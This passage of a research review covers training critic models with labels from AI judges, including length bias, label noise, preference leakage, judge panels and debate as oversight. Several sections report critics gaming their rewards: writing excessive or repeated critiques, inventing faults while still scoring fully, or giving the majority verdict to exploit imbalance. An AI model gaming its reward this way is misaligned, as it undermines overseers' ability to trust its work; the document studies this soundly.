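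Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a model's learned scores rank all texts as the true scores do, the model will write better texts on average than the reference model, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. They also show that position bias can act like random error. For example, if the errors from position bias in KC's English test were unrelated to the content, DPO's loss would be the same as with 18.5% of labels flipped at random.

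The proofs assume unlimited data and the same flip rate for every pair. As Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge, labels for similar texts are more likely to be wrong, and two critiques of one solution are often similar. A judge can also have a low average error rate but a high one on some kinds of pair. Suppose the worse critique is longer in a third of pairs, and a judge gets 60% of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall error rate is 20%, but most labels in that third favour the worse critique. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that such labels push a model towards worse texts.

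### A model of length bias

A simple model of a judge with length bias makes its log-odds of choosing one critique over another a weighted sum of two differences:

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\text{ chosen})}{P(c_2\text{ chosen})}=a\,[U(c_1)-U(c_2)]+b\,[L(c_1)-L(c_2)]$$

Here $U$ is a critique's utility, $L$ is its length, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights the judge gives them. If longer critiques help the actor, $U$ already includes that benefit, so $b$ measures only the preference for length itself.

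This is the Bradley–Terry model with a hidden score of $aU+bL$. The critic that fits it perfectly is

$$\pi(c\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{aU(c)+bL(c)}{\beta}\right)$$

The critic learns the length term from the labels. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes the estimate of $b$ more precise but doesn't bring it closer to zero. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument about human raters whose temporary condition affects their choices. In one of its examples, the bias moves a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53. With $\beta$ at 0.1, even this small shift would make a perfect DPO fit multiply the ratio of the favoured text's probability to the other's by 3.3, compared with the ratio before training.

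The model simplifies by assuming that length is the only bias, that its effect is proportional to the number of extra words, and that both weights are the same for every problem. It also assumes that the critic fits the labels perfectly, which real training doesn't achieve.

The form of the equation has some empirical support. Hou and colleagues fitted judges' choices between scientific answers with a logistic model that adds up differences in length, unique content and citations. They let the weights vary with the subject, the type of question and the pair of models that wrote the answers, so constant weights are at best an approximation. They had no measure of utility.

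### Why pairs of successful critiques are vulnerable

Suppose $a$ is 4, chosen only for illustration, and $b$ is 0.8 per 100 words, roughly the value implied by Soumik's test of Llama 3.3-70B. In the table, the worse critique is always 100 words longer.

| Utility of the better critique | Utility of the worse critique | Judge picks the better one if $b=0$ | Judge picks the better one if $b=0.8$ |
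|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 94% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 60% | 40% |

The bias changes few labels when the difference in utility is large, but it reverses the majority when the difference is small. At these weights, 100 extra words outweigh any utility difference below 0.2.

Requiring both critiques to have led to a correct answer, as ReflectEvo did, tends to leave pairs that differ little in utility. Suppose half the critiques of a solution have a utility of 0.9 and half have 0.1. Two critiques drawn at random have different utilities 50% of the time. Among critiques that pass one correctness check, 90% have a utility of 0.9, so only 18% of pairs differ. In the other 82%, the critiques have equal utility, so only their length affects which one the judge is more likely to choose.

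The check doesn't always have this effect. If only one critique in ten has a utility of 0.9 and the rest have 0.05, the check removes most of the poor ones, and the share of unequal pairs rises from 18% to 44%. About 13.5% of critiques would succeed in this example, close to the 13.9% in ReflectEvo. However, Llama-3-8B repaired slightly more LogiQA answers by retrying than by using its untrained reflections. Many successful reflections may therefore have contributed little, which would make their utilities similar.

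### DPO under label noise

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and length-related label errors. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH collection of human preferences after flipping some labels, either at random or according to response length. The length-related flips made shorter responses look better. Most judges with a length bias favour longer responses, but the test still shows what happens when errors consistently favour one kind of response. They then measured how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

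Nishimori and colleagues tested only randomly flipped labels. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o mini to compare the model's responses with reference responses. They report win rates averaged over ten random seeds.

| Plain DPO | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, HH, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
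| Cho and colleagues, HH, length-related | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH, random | 84.5 | – | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback, random | 60.3 | – | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered Pythia's accuracy by one percentage point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points, leaving it barely better than guessing. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as more labels are flipped by length, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the gap between random and length-based flipping at 10% and 20% is much larger.

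Methods designed for noisy labels may not help with a shared bias. Dr. DPO, one such method, scored 58.8% when 40% of labels were flipped at random, slightly above plain DPO. When 40% were flipped in a way related to length, it scored 44.9%, below both plain DPO and guessing. Nishimori and colleagues replaced DPO's logistic loss with a sigmoid loss, which limits how much any single mislabelled pair can contribute. With 40% of labels flipped at random on UltraFeedback, this raised the win rate from 55.5% to 60.7%. They didn't train language models on labels whose errors depend on the pair's content.

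Random errors may do more harm in reasoning than these averages suggest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that overall accuracy fell only slightly when a quarter of the labels were random. As the noise increased, accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety.

### Length growth in training

If a judge's labels favour longer texts, models trained on them should write longer texts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to isolating the effect of the labels. It trained models by DPO on the same set of responses, labelled either by GPT-4o or by a rule that preferred the larger model's response. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The paper gives GPT-4o's length bias as a likely cause, although GPT-4o might also have chosen longer responses because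 they had more content.

A judge with the same bias then rates longer answers higher. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured how much DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models, first in an ordinary comparison and then against answers of similar length. The gain fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, so about a third of it depended on length. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it fell from 8.3 to 7.0 points, or by about a sixth.

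Growth in answer length can compound when a developer repeats the cycle of writing, labelling and training. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds without a length penalty produced answers about three times as long as GPT-4's. The win rate adjusted for length was 12%, far below the unadjusted one. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) had a model label new pairs with its own DPO scores. The chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length term subtracted from the scores, they were on average 21 characters shorter.

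That correction estimates $bL$ and subtracts it. If the estimate is too low, some bias remains, and if it is too high, the labels penalise useful detail. Penalties also don't always have much effect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a penalty on the labels reduced average length only from 1,709 to 1,689, and one inside the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613.

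None of these length studies trained a critic. DPCO-trained critics wrote thorough but vague critiques, which fits the model's prediction, but the comparison with RCO didn't isolate the effect of length.

### Preference leakage

A judge's preferences can also distort the evaluation of a model trained with its help. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B to imitate each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies against one another.

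Their score measures how far a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate across the two judges, as a percentage of that average. For instance, if GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 61.8% and Gemini gives that student 38.2%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's rate is 11.8 points higher, which is 23.6% of the average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

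For Mistral, the score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were the two judges, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage was therefore strong in some combinations and absent in others, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama have similar tastes. Further tests with Mistral, GPT-4o and Gemini varied the relationship between the judge and the training data, and the way the student learned:

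| Relationship or training method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge only labelled pairs, and the student learned by DPO | 5.2% |

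The DPO result is the most relevant to judge labels on critiques. For that experiment, Li, Sun and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written data, then sampled two responses to each prompt and had each judge choose between them. The model picked up much less of the judge's preferences from labels than from imitation. A developer who has a judge write critiques as well as label them should therefore expect more leakage than one who uses the judge only for labels.

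The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem. However, a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests the judges responded partly to style.

Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, which is encouraging for critiques of reasoning, although the study tested only answers. Leakage was highest in the smallest students, and critics are often small. A developer can avoid most of the problem by testing the critic on checked refinements or with an unrelated judge.

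### When the judge keeps scoring new critiques

With a fixed set of labels, the judge's mistakes about critiques outside that set don't enter the data. If the judge scores new critiques throughout training, the critic can find critiques that the judge overrates, and each high score makes similar ones more probable. Random errors still tend to average out because the critic can't reproduce them, but the critic can reproduce any feature that reliably raises the score.

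GRPO, which Kim and colleagues used to train their critics, can amplify small biases because it divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four equally useful critiques receive scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.2, and the last gets its extra 0.2 for length. Its adjusted score is 1.73. If the scores were 3, 3, 3 and 9 because the last critique was far better, its adjusted score would also be 1.73. GRPO would therefore push the critic towards length in the first case as strongly as towards usefulness in the second.

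Wang, Wang and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation in models that write critiques. When they rewarded models for recall, the models wrote far too many criticisms, and their training rewards rose while their benchmark results fell. Switching to F1 only delayed the problem. Late in a long training run, the model learned to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became excessively long, and its reward for matching human critiques kept rising while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

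A critic can also earn full reward while inventing errors. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list the faults in a mathematical proof and rate the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. They initially rewarded it only for following the required format and matching experts' ratings. On a flawed proof, it could report faults that didn't exist and still receive the full reward if its rating was right. Critique B in the tank problem would do equally well, because it correctly rejects the answer of 50, although for the wrong reason.

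Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the critic reported were real and justified its rating. They trained the meta-verifier on examples of the critic's analyses that experts had scored. Multiplying the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the critic's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96. The critic's ratings of proofs stayed equally accurate, so a test of ratings alone would not have shown this improvement. Because the meta-verifier was used for both the reward and the measurement, some of the increase could come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

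A critic can game its reward this way even when answers are checked. *Critique to Verify* (2025) rewarded a critic for correctly judging solutions and found that it exploited an imbalance between right and wrong solutions. A critic can do this by giving every solution the more common verdict. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

Kim and colleagues compared three rewards on writing tasks: a score for the critique, a score for the revision, and a joint score for both. The joint score led to the best final texts, and an 8-billion-parameter critic trained with it outperformed an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. A judge's rating of the critique alone is thus a poor target, even when the judge can rate the critic's new output.

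Updating the scorer as the critic changes can help it stay accurate. To reduce the need for human critiques, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how well a new critique would match a human one. This scorer gradually became less accurate as the critic's writing changed if they left it fixed, but its accuracy stayed high when they updated it at each step with the critic's latest output. The updates used examples that had human critiques, so the scorer wasn't learning only from its own judgments.

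## Do stronger, better informed or more numerous judges give better labels?

A developer who distrusts a judge's labels can use a stronger judge, give the judge more information about the problem, or combine the verdicts of several judges. So far, the evidence is best for giving the judge more information. Strength has mattered less once a judge is moderately accurate, and adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes, as current models often do.

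### Stronger judges

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of judge strength by training one critic, Llama-3-8B, with six different judges. They kept the rest of the RCO procedure the same, so the judges compared refinements rather than critiques. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, GPT-4o, the specialised judge Skywork-Critic-8B, the small reward models InternLM2-7B-Reward and PairRM, and the untrained critic itself.

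The table shows each judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses, and two results for the critic trained with that judge. Both results come from GPT-4, which compared the refinements with the first solutions (utility, multiplied by 100) and rated the refinements from 1 to 10.

| Judge used in training | Accuracy on RewardBench | Utility of the trained critic | Rating of the refinements |
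|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 | 6.59 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.3% | 83.9 | 6.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 86.1% | 84.3 | 6.62 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 | 6.64 |
| The critic itself | 69.7% | 82.6 | 6.62 |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 | 6.38 |
| None (untrained critic) | – | 75.8 | 6.33 |

Only PairRM, which was barely better than guessing on RewardBench, produced a clearly worse critic. Among judges with 70% to 90% accuracy, more accurate judges didn't consistently produce better critics. Using the critic as its own judge led to an improvement of 6.8 points, about three quarters of the 8.9 points gained with GPT-4o as the judge. Small differences in the table mean little, partly because the paper's figure of 83.9 for Skywork doesn't match its five task scores, which average 81.5.

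A weak judge may do well here because each utility averages ten verdicts and the critic learns from 32,000 critiques, so the judge's random errors partly cancel. RewardBench is also only a rough guide to how well a judge compares a refinement with a first solution. And because GPT-4 scored the results, any preference it shares with the training judges would count as quality.

The result applies only partly to judges that compare critiques. If models find critiques harder to compare than refinements, as people did, the gap between weak and strong judges might be wider for critiques. Yu and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare critiques, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would have given better labels.

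How a judge gives its verdict can matter as much as how strong the judge is. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer's reward depended on how many it met. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded the trained models on four test sets. The table shows the paper's scores out of 100, averaged over both trained models and all four test sets.

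| What the judge writes for each criterion | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A critique, then true or false | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| True or false only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True or false, then a critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| A critique, then a rating from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |

The stronger judge produced better models when the judge wrote a critique before giving its verdict, but the weaker judge did about as well or slightly better when the verdict came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then reach a mistaken verdict because of it. In Soumik's tests, reasoning first didn't lower any judge's agreement with people, but those judges were much stronger than Qwen2.5-3B.

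More accurate verdicts didn't always produce better models. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet models trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Likewise, a critic would learn nothing from a judge that called every reasonable critique "sound". Accuracy here means agreement with the majority of three stronger models (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2), so mistakes that all three share would count as correct.

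### What a known answer can settle

The evidence that information helps judges is more direct. In the tests on single critiques, judges did much better when they had a reference critique. This may not hold for a reference answer, which gives only the result and doesn't identify the error. Experiments in which a judge chooses between the same critiques with and without the answer are hard to find, so the claim that the answer alone helps rests mostly on reasoning.

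A judge that knows the correct answer can see at once that critique C is wrong, because it accepts the answer of 50 litres. The judge can also test any critique that proposes a definite correction by carrying out the correction. The critique passes if the result matches the reference answer.

How much a pass proves depends on how easily a false critique could pass by luck. Suppose half the critiques are sound, a sound one passes 90% of the time, and a flawed one passes with probability $f$. Then

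$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+f}$$

A reference answer is much more informative for open calculations than for multiple-choice questions. In a problem with a numerical answer, a flawed critique might pass only 5% of the time ($f = 0.05$), and a pass would raise the probability that the critique is sound from 50% to 95%. In a multiple-choice question with four options, the critique has already ruled out the actor's answer, so a flawed critique that leads to one of the other three at random passes a third of the time. A pass then raises the probability only to 73%.

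Even if the judge applies the reference answer perfectly, a match doesn't identify the faulty step or expose a false complaint that a critique adds to a true one. The answer also doesn't show whether the actor will understand the advice. Critique D passes the test by giving away the answer, so a judge that relies on the reference answer could reward critiques for doing this.

For a summary or a research report, a source document can partly replace a reference answer. A judge who has the original article can check a critique's claim that a summary gets a date wrong, rather than only deciding whether the claim sounds plausible. Earlier reading-comprehension experiments, summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), support this. Hearing two models argue helped judges who couldn't see the passage, partly because the models supplied evidence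 from it. The benefit shrank when the judges could read the passage themselves. A source document still isn't enough to settle whether an omission matters, because that depends on what the summary is for.

Developers can also use extra information to train the judge, which then works without it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, had a large model, Qwen3.5-397B, list the differences between pairs of responses and mark which ones mattered. They kept a list only if the large model's choice matched the label in the data and its quotations really appeared in the responses. A small judge then learned to compare the responses by writing a list of its own. Its reward was

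$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{verdict correct}]\times\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)}s_{ij}$$

where $K$ is the number of points in the reference list and $s_{ij}$, from 0 to 1, measures how well the judge's point $i$ matches reference point $j$. Each point can match only one other. If the judge fully matches three of four reference points and picks the right response, it earns 0.75. If it picks the wrong response, it earns nothing. Only the first $K$ points count, so a judge can't raise its reward by listing every difference it can think of.

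The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.1% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, against 79.6% for GPT-4o. Its lead came from RM-Bench, which tests whether style can mislead a judge, while GPT-4o was slightly ahead on RewardBench. The best of the other judges built on the same base model averaged 78.3%, but those judges were trained on different data, so the reference lists may not explain the whole difference. The pairs contained ordinary responses rather than critiques. For critiques A and B, the list would include the fact that they place the error in different steps, and would mark the difference in length as unimportant.

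Withholding information can also improve a judgement. Chen and colleagues had the large model write the criteria for each comparison from the list of differences, without showing it the responses. If it had seen them, it could have chosen one first and then written criteria to justify the choice.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar separation to turn a judge's verdicts into feedback. In one call, the judge read the criteria and chose up to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. It then wrote the feedback in a second call that didn't include the criteria. One revision with this feedback raised average scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The same arrangement could keep a reference answer from leaking into critiques.

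### More judges

Suppose three judges each pick the better critique in 70% of pairs, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.343+0.441=0.784$$

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. Five such judges would reach 84%. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel stays at 70% and costs three times as much as one judge. Voting lowers accuracy when independent judges are each right less than half the time. Three independent judges with GPT-4o mini's 27% accuracy on critiques would produce a correct majority 18% of the time.

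Real errors probably fall between these extremes, because some pairs mislead every judge. Suppose each judge is 90% accurate on three quarters of the pairs and 10% accurate on the rest, where the worse critique is long, tidy and confident. Each judge still averages 70%. A majority vote of three judges is right on 97% of the easy pairs but only 3% of the misleading ones, or 74% overall. Adding more such judges could not raise the accuracy above 75%.

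The last two columns of the table show what happens if the developer keeps only pairs on which all three judges agree.

| How the judges' errors are related | Majority is right | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78% | 37% | 93% |
| Some pairs mislead every judge | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Identical | 70% | 100% | 70% |

Filtering by agreement works very well against independent errors, but it lets through most of the pairs that mislead everyone.

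Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that very different judges make many of the same errors. They compared three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. The judges rated essays, dialogues and other texts that people had already rated. On the 84 ratings that Jev got wrong with the greatest confidence, 242 of the three language models' 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

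Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the first model's errors. Some repetition would occur even without shared mistakes, because judges may generally be too strict or too lenient. From this alone, the researchers expected 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. When Perplexity's Decider was the first model, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%.

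Panels did as badly as these figures suggest. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined the judges by taking the median rating, the panel was not significantly more accurate than its best single member in any condition. They also tried accepting the cheap model's verdicts when it was confident and sending the other cases to a language model. With the smaller language models, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, though it often cut the cost by more than half.

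Some of the shared errors may not be errors. On texts with several human raters, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with one another. The judges also lacked the raters' original instructions, so they could all have made the same mistakes by not knowing the raters' rules. In that case, better instructions would help more than another judge. The texts weren't critiques, but a panel choosing between critiques A and B would also share errors if all its judges favored polished writing.

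### Keeping only agreed labels

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, filtered training data by agreement, although they labelled single responses instead of pairs. Mistral-7B wrote 54,236 responses. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every response from 1 to 10, the first for helpfulness, the second for factual accuracy and the third for conciseness, and a fourth copy deducted up to 0.15 for flaws. The researchers kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, or as a bad example if all were at most 4, as long as the scores didn't vary too much. Only 1,871 responses (3.45%) passed.

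They then trained Mistral-7B with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single texts marked good or bad. The table gives MT-Bench scores, which GPT-4o assigned on a scale of 1 to 10, and accuracy on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions.

| Training data | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| 1,871 random responses | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| 1,871 responses picked by the helpfulness score alone | 7.18 | 53.2% |
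| 1,871 responses on which all three scores agreed | 7.50 | 57.3% |

Filtering by agreement clearly worked better than filtering by one score, but the evidence is weaker for reasoning. The model's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness score penalised long derivations. The same rule could discard a critique that needs several steps to show where a calculation went wrong. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama-3.1-8B, its MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

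The three copies didn't vote on the same question, so their agreement doesn't cancel errors as the calculation for three judges assumes. Their agreement selects responses that are good or bad in every respect, which are probably easier to label. Replacing Qwen3-8B with either Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini changed more than a quarter of the selected responses but left the MT-Bench score at 7.45 or 7.46, which is further evidence that a stronger judge isn't always better. Yao and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, since the evaluators can share factual errors and stylistic biases.

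It is also unclear how much the limit on variation contributed. If all three scores lie between 7 and 10, their variance can't exceed 2, or 3 using the sample formula, so the limit of 2.5 should exclude few responses. Yet removing the limit more than doubled the number kept, to 4,297.

### Debate between models

An extra model can also help by raising an objection for the judge to check. Elasky and colleagues tested this with judges weaker than the models they supervised. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then stated whether it agreed and why. The judge read both and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge saw only the solver's solution and argument.

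The researchers scored the judge by the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so it couldn't do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
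| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt reduced the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points. With debate, judges in those pairings were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution and about as likely to reject a correct one. When critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong solution. They invented objections less often, especially on the puzzles.

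Elasky and colleagues propose that, for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges and the judges mostly summarised what they had read. Because the conditions failed together and the study has only five pairings, it can't show which one matters more.

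One objection was enough, since letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. Verdicts with and without the extra round agreed in 94% to 99% of cases in the three successful pairings. On the programming problems, adding a second advocate for the solution still gave worse results than debate. That result fits the calculation for three judges, because another model of the same kind making the same case adds no independent check.

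In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and got similar labels. Debate is more useful when the developer doesn't fully trust the stronger model and wants it to give reasons that a weaker one can check.

The judges in this study labelled solutions, but a developer could adapt the method to critiques by having another model challenge each one. For critique B, the challenge might be that 20% of 50 is 10, so the actor calculated the loss correctly. The judge would only have to check one multiplication instead of searching three paragraphs for a false claim. Nobody has shown that this gives better preference labels, and it would fail if the judge repeated the challenge without doing the multiplication.

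### When no judge is stronger than the critic

A stronger judge isn't always available, and a model can overtake its judges during development. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B for professional work in law, tax and journalism. They report that their model eventually outperformed the open-weight models used to develop it, including those used as judges, and could replace them in developing future versions.

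A critic can judge its own output, as Llama-3-8B did in the RCO experiment by Yu and colleagues. Training might also make it a better judge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.7% to 77.6% after RCO training on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's verdicts on refinements, although it had never practised choosing between responses. When it was trained instead on the same judge's choices between critiques, its accuracy fell to 65.6%. A developer who plans to use the critic as the next judge therefore has another reason to train it on verdicts about refinements.

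Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, trained models to choose between their own analyses. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B compared two responses from HelpSteer3 eight times, each time writing an analysis and naming a winner. When only some of the verdicts matched the human preference, the researchers paired an analysis that led to a matching verdict with one that didn't. The pairs have outcome labels, so the method needs no stronger judge. The researchers then trained the model on about 13,700 ordinary comparisons and 3,400 pairs of analyses.

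After training, the model again writes eight analyses of each new pair. It selects the analysis with the highest confidence, measured by the probabilities of its least certain words, and compares each of the other seven with it. The analyses that win these comparisons vote on the final verdict. This method raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 72.7% to 76.4%, using 15 calls to the model. A majority vote over 15 separate analyses, which used the same amount of computing, reached 73.6%.

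Choosing between analyses accounts for less than half of that 2.8-point difference. The model trained on pairs of analyses reached 75.2% with a single analysis, so the other 14 calls added 1.2 points. In a separate test on two benchmarks, replacing the chosen analyses with the same number of random ones lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Learning to compare analyses seems to have helped more by improving the model's ordinary judgement than by helping it pick the right analysis afterwards.

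The method also depends on the model being right at least some of the time. If all eight analyses accept critique B's account of the loss, there is no correct analysis to learn from during training or to choose afterwards. The human preferences can show that the final verdict is wrong, but the correction that 20% of 50 is 10 has to come from another source.
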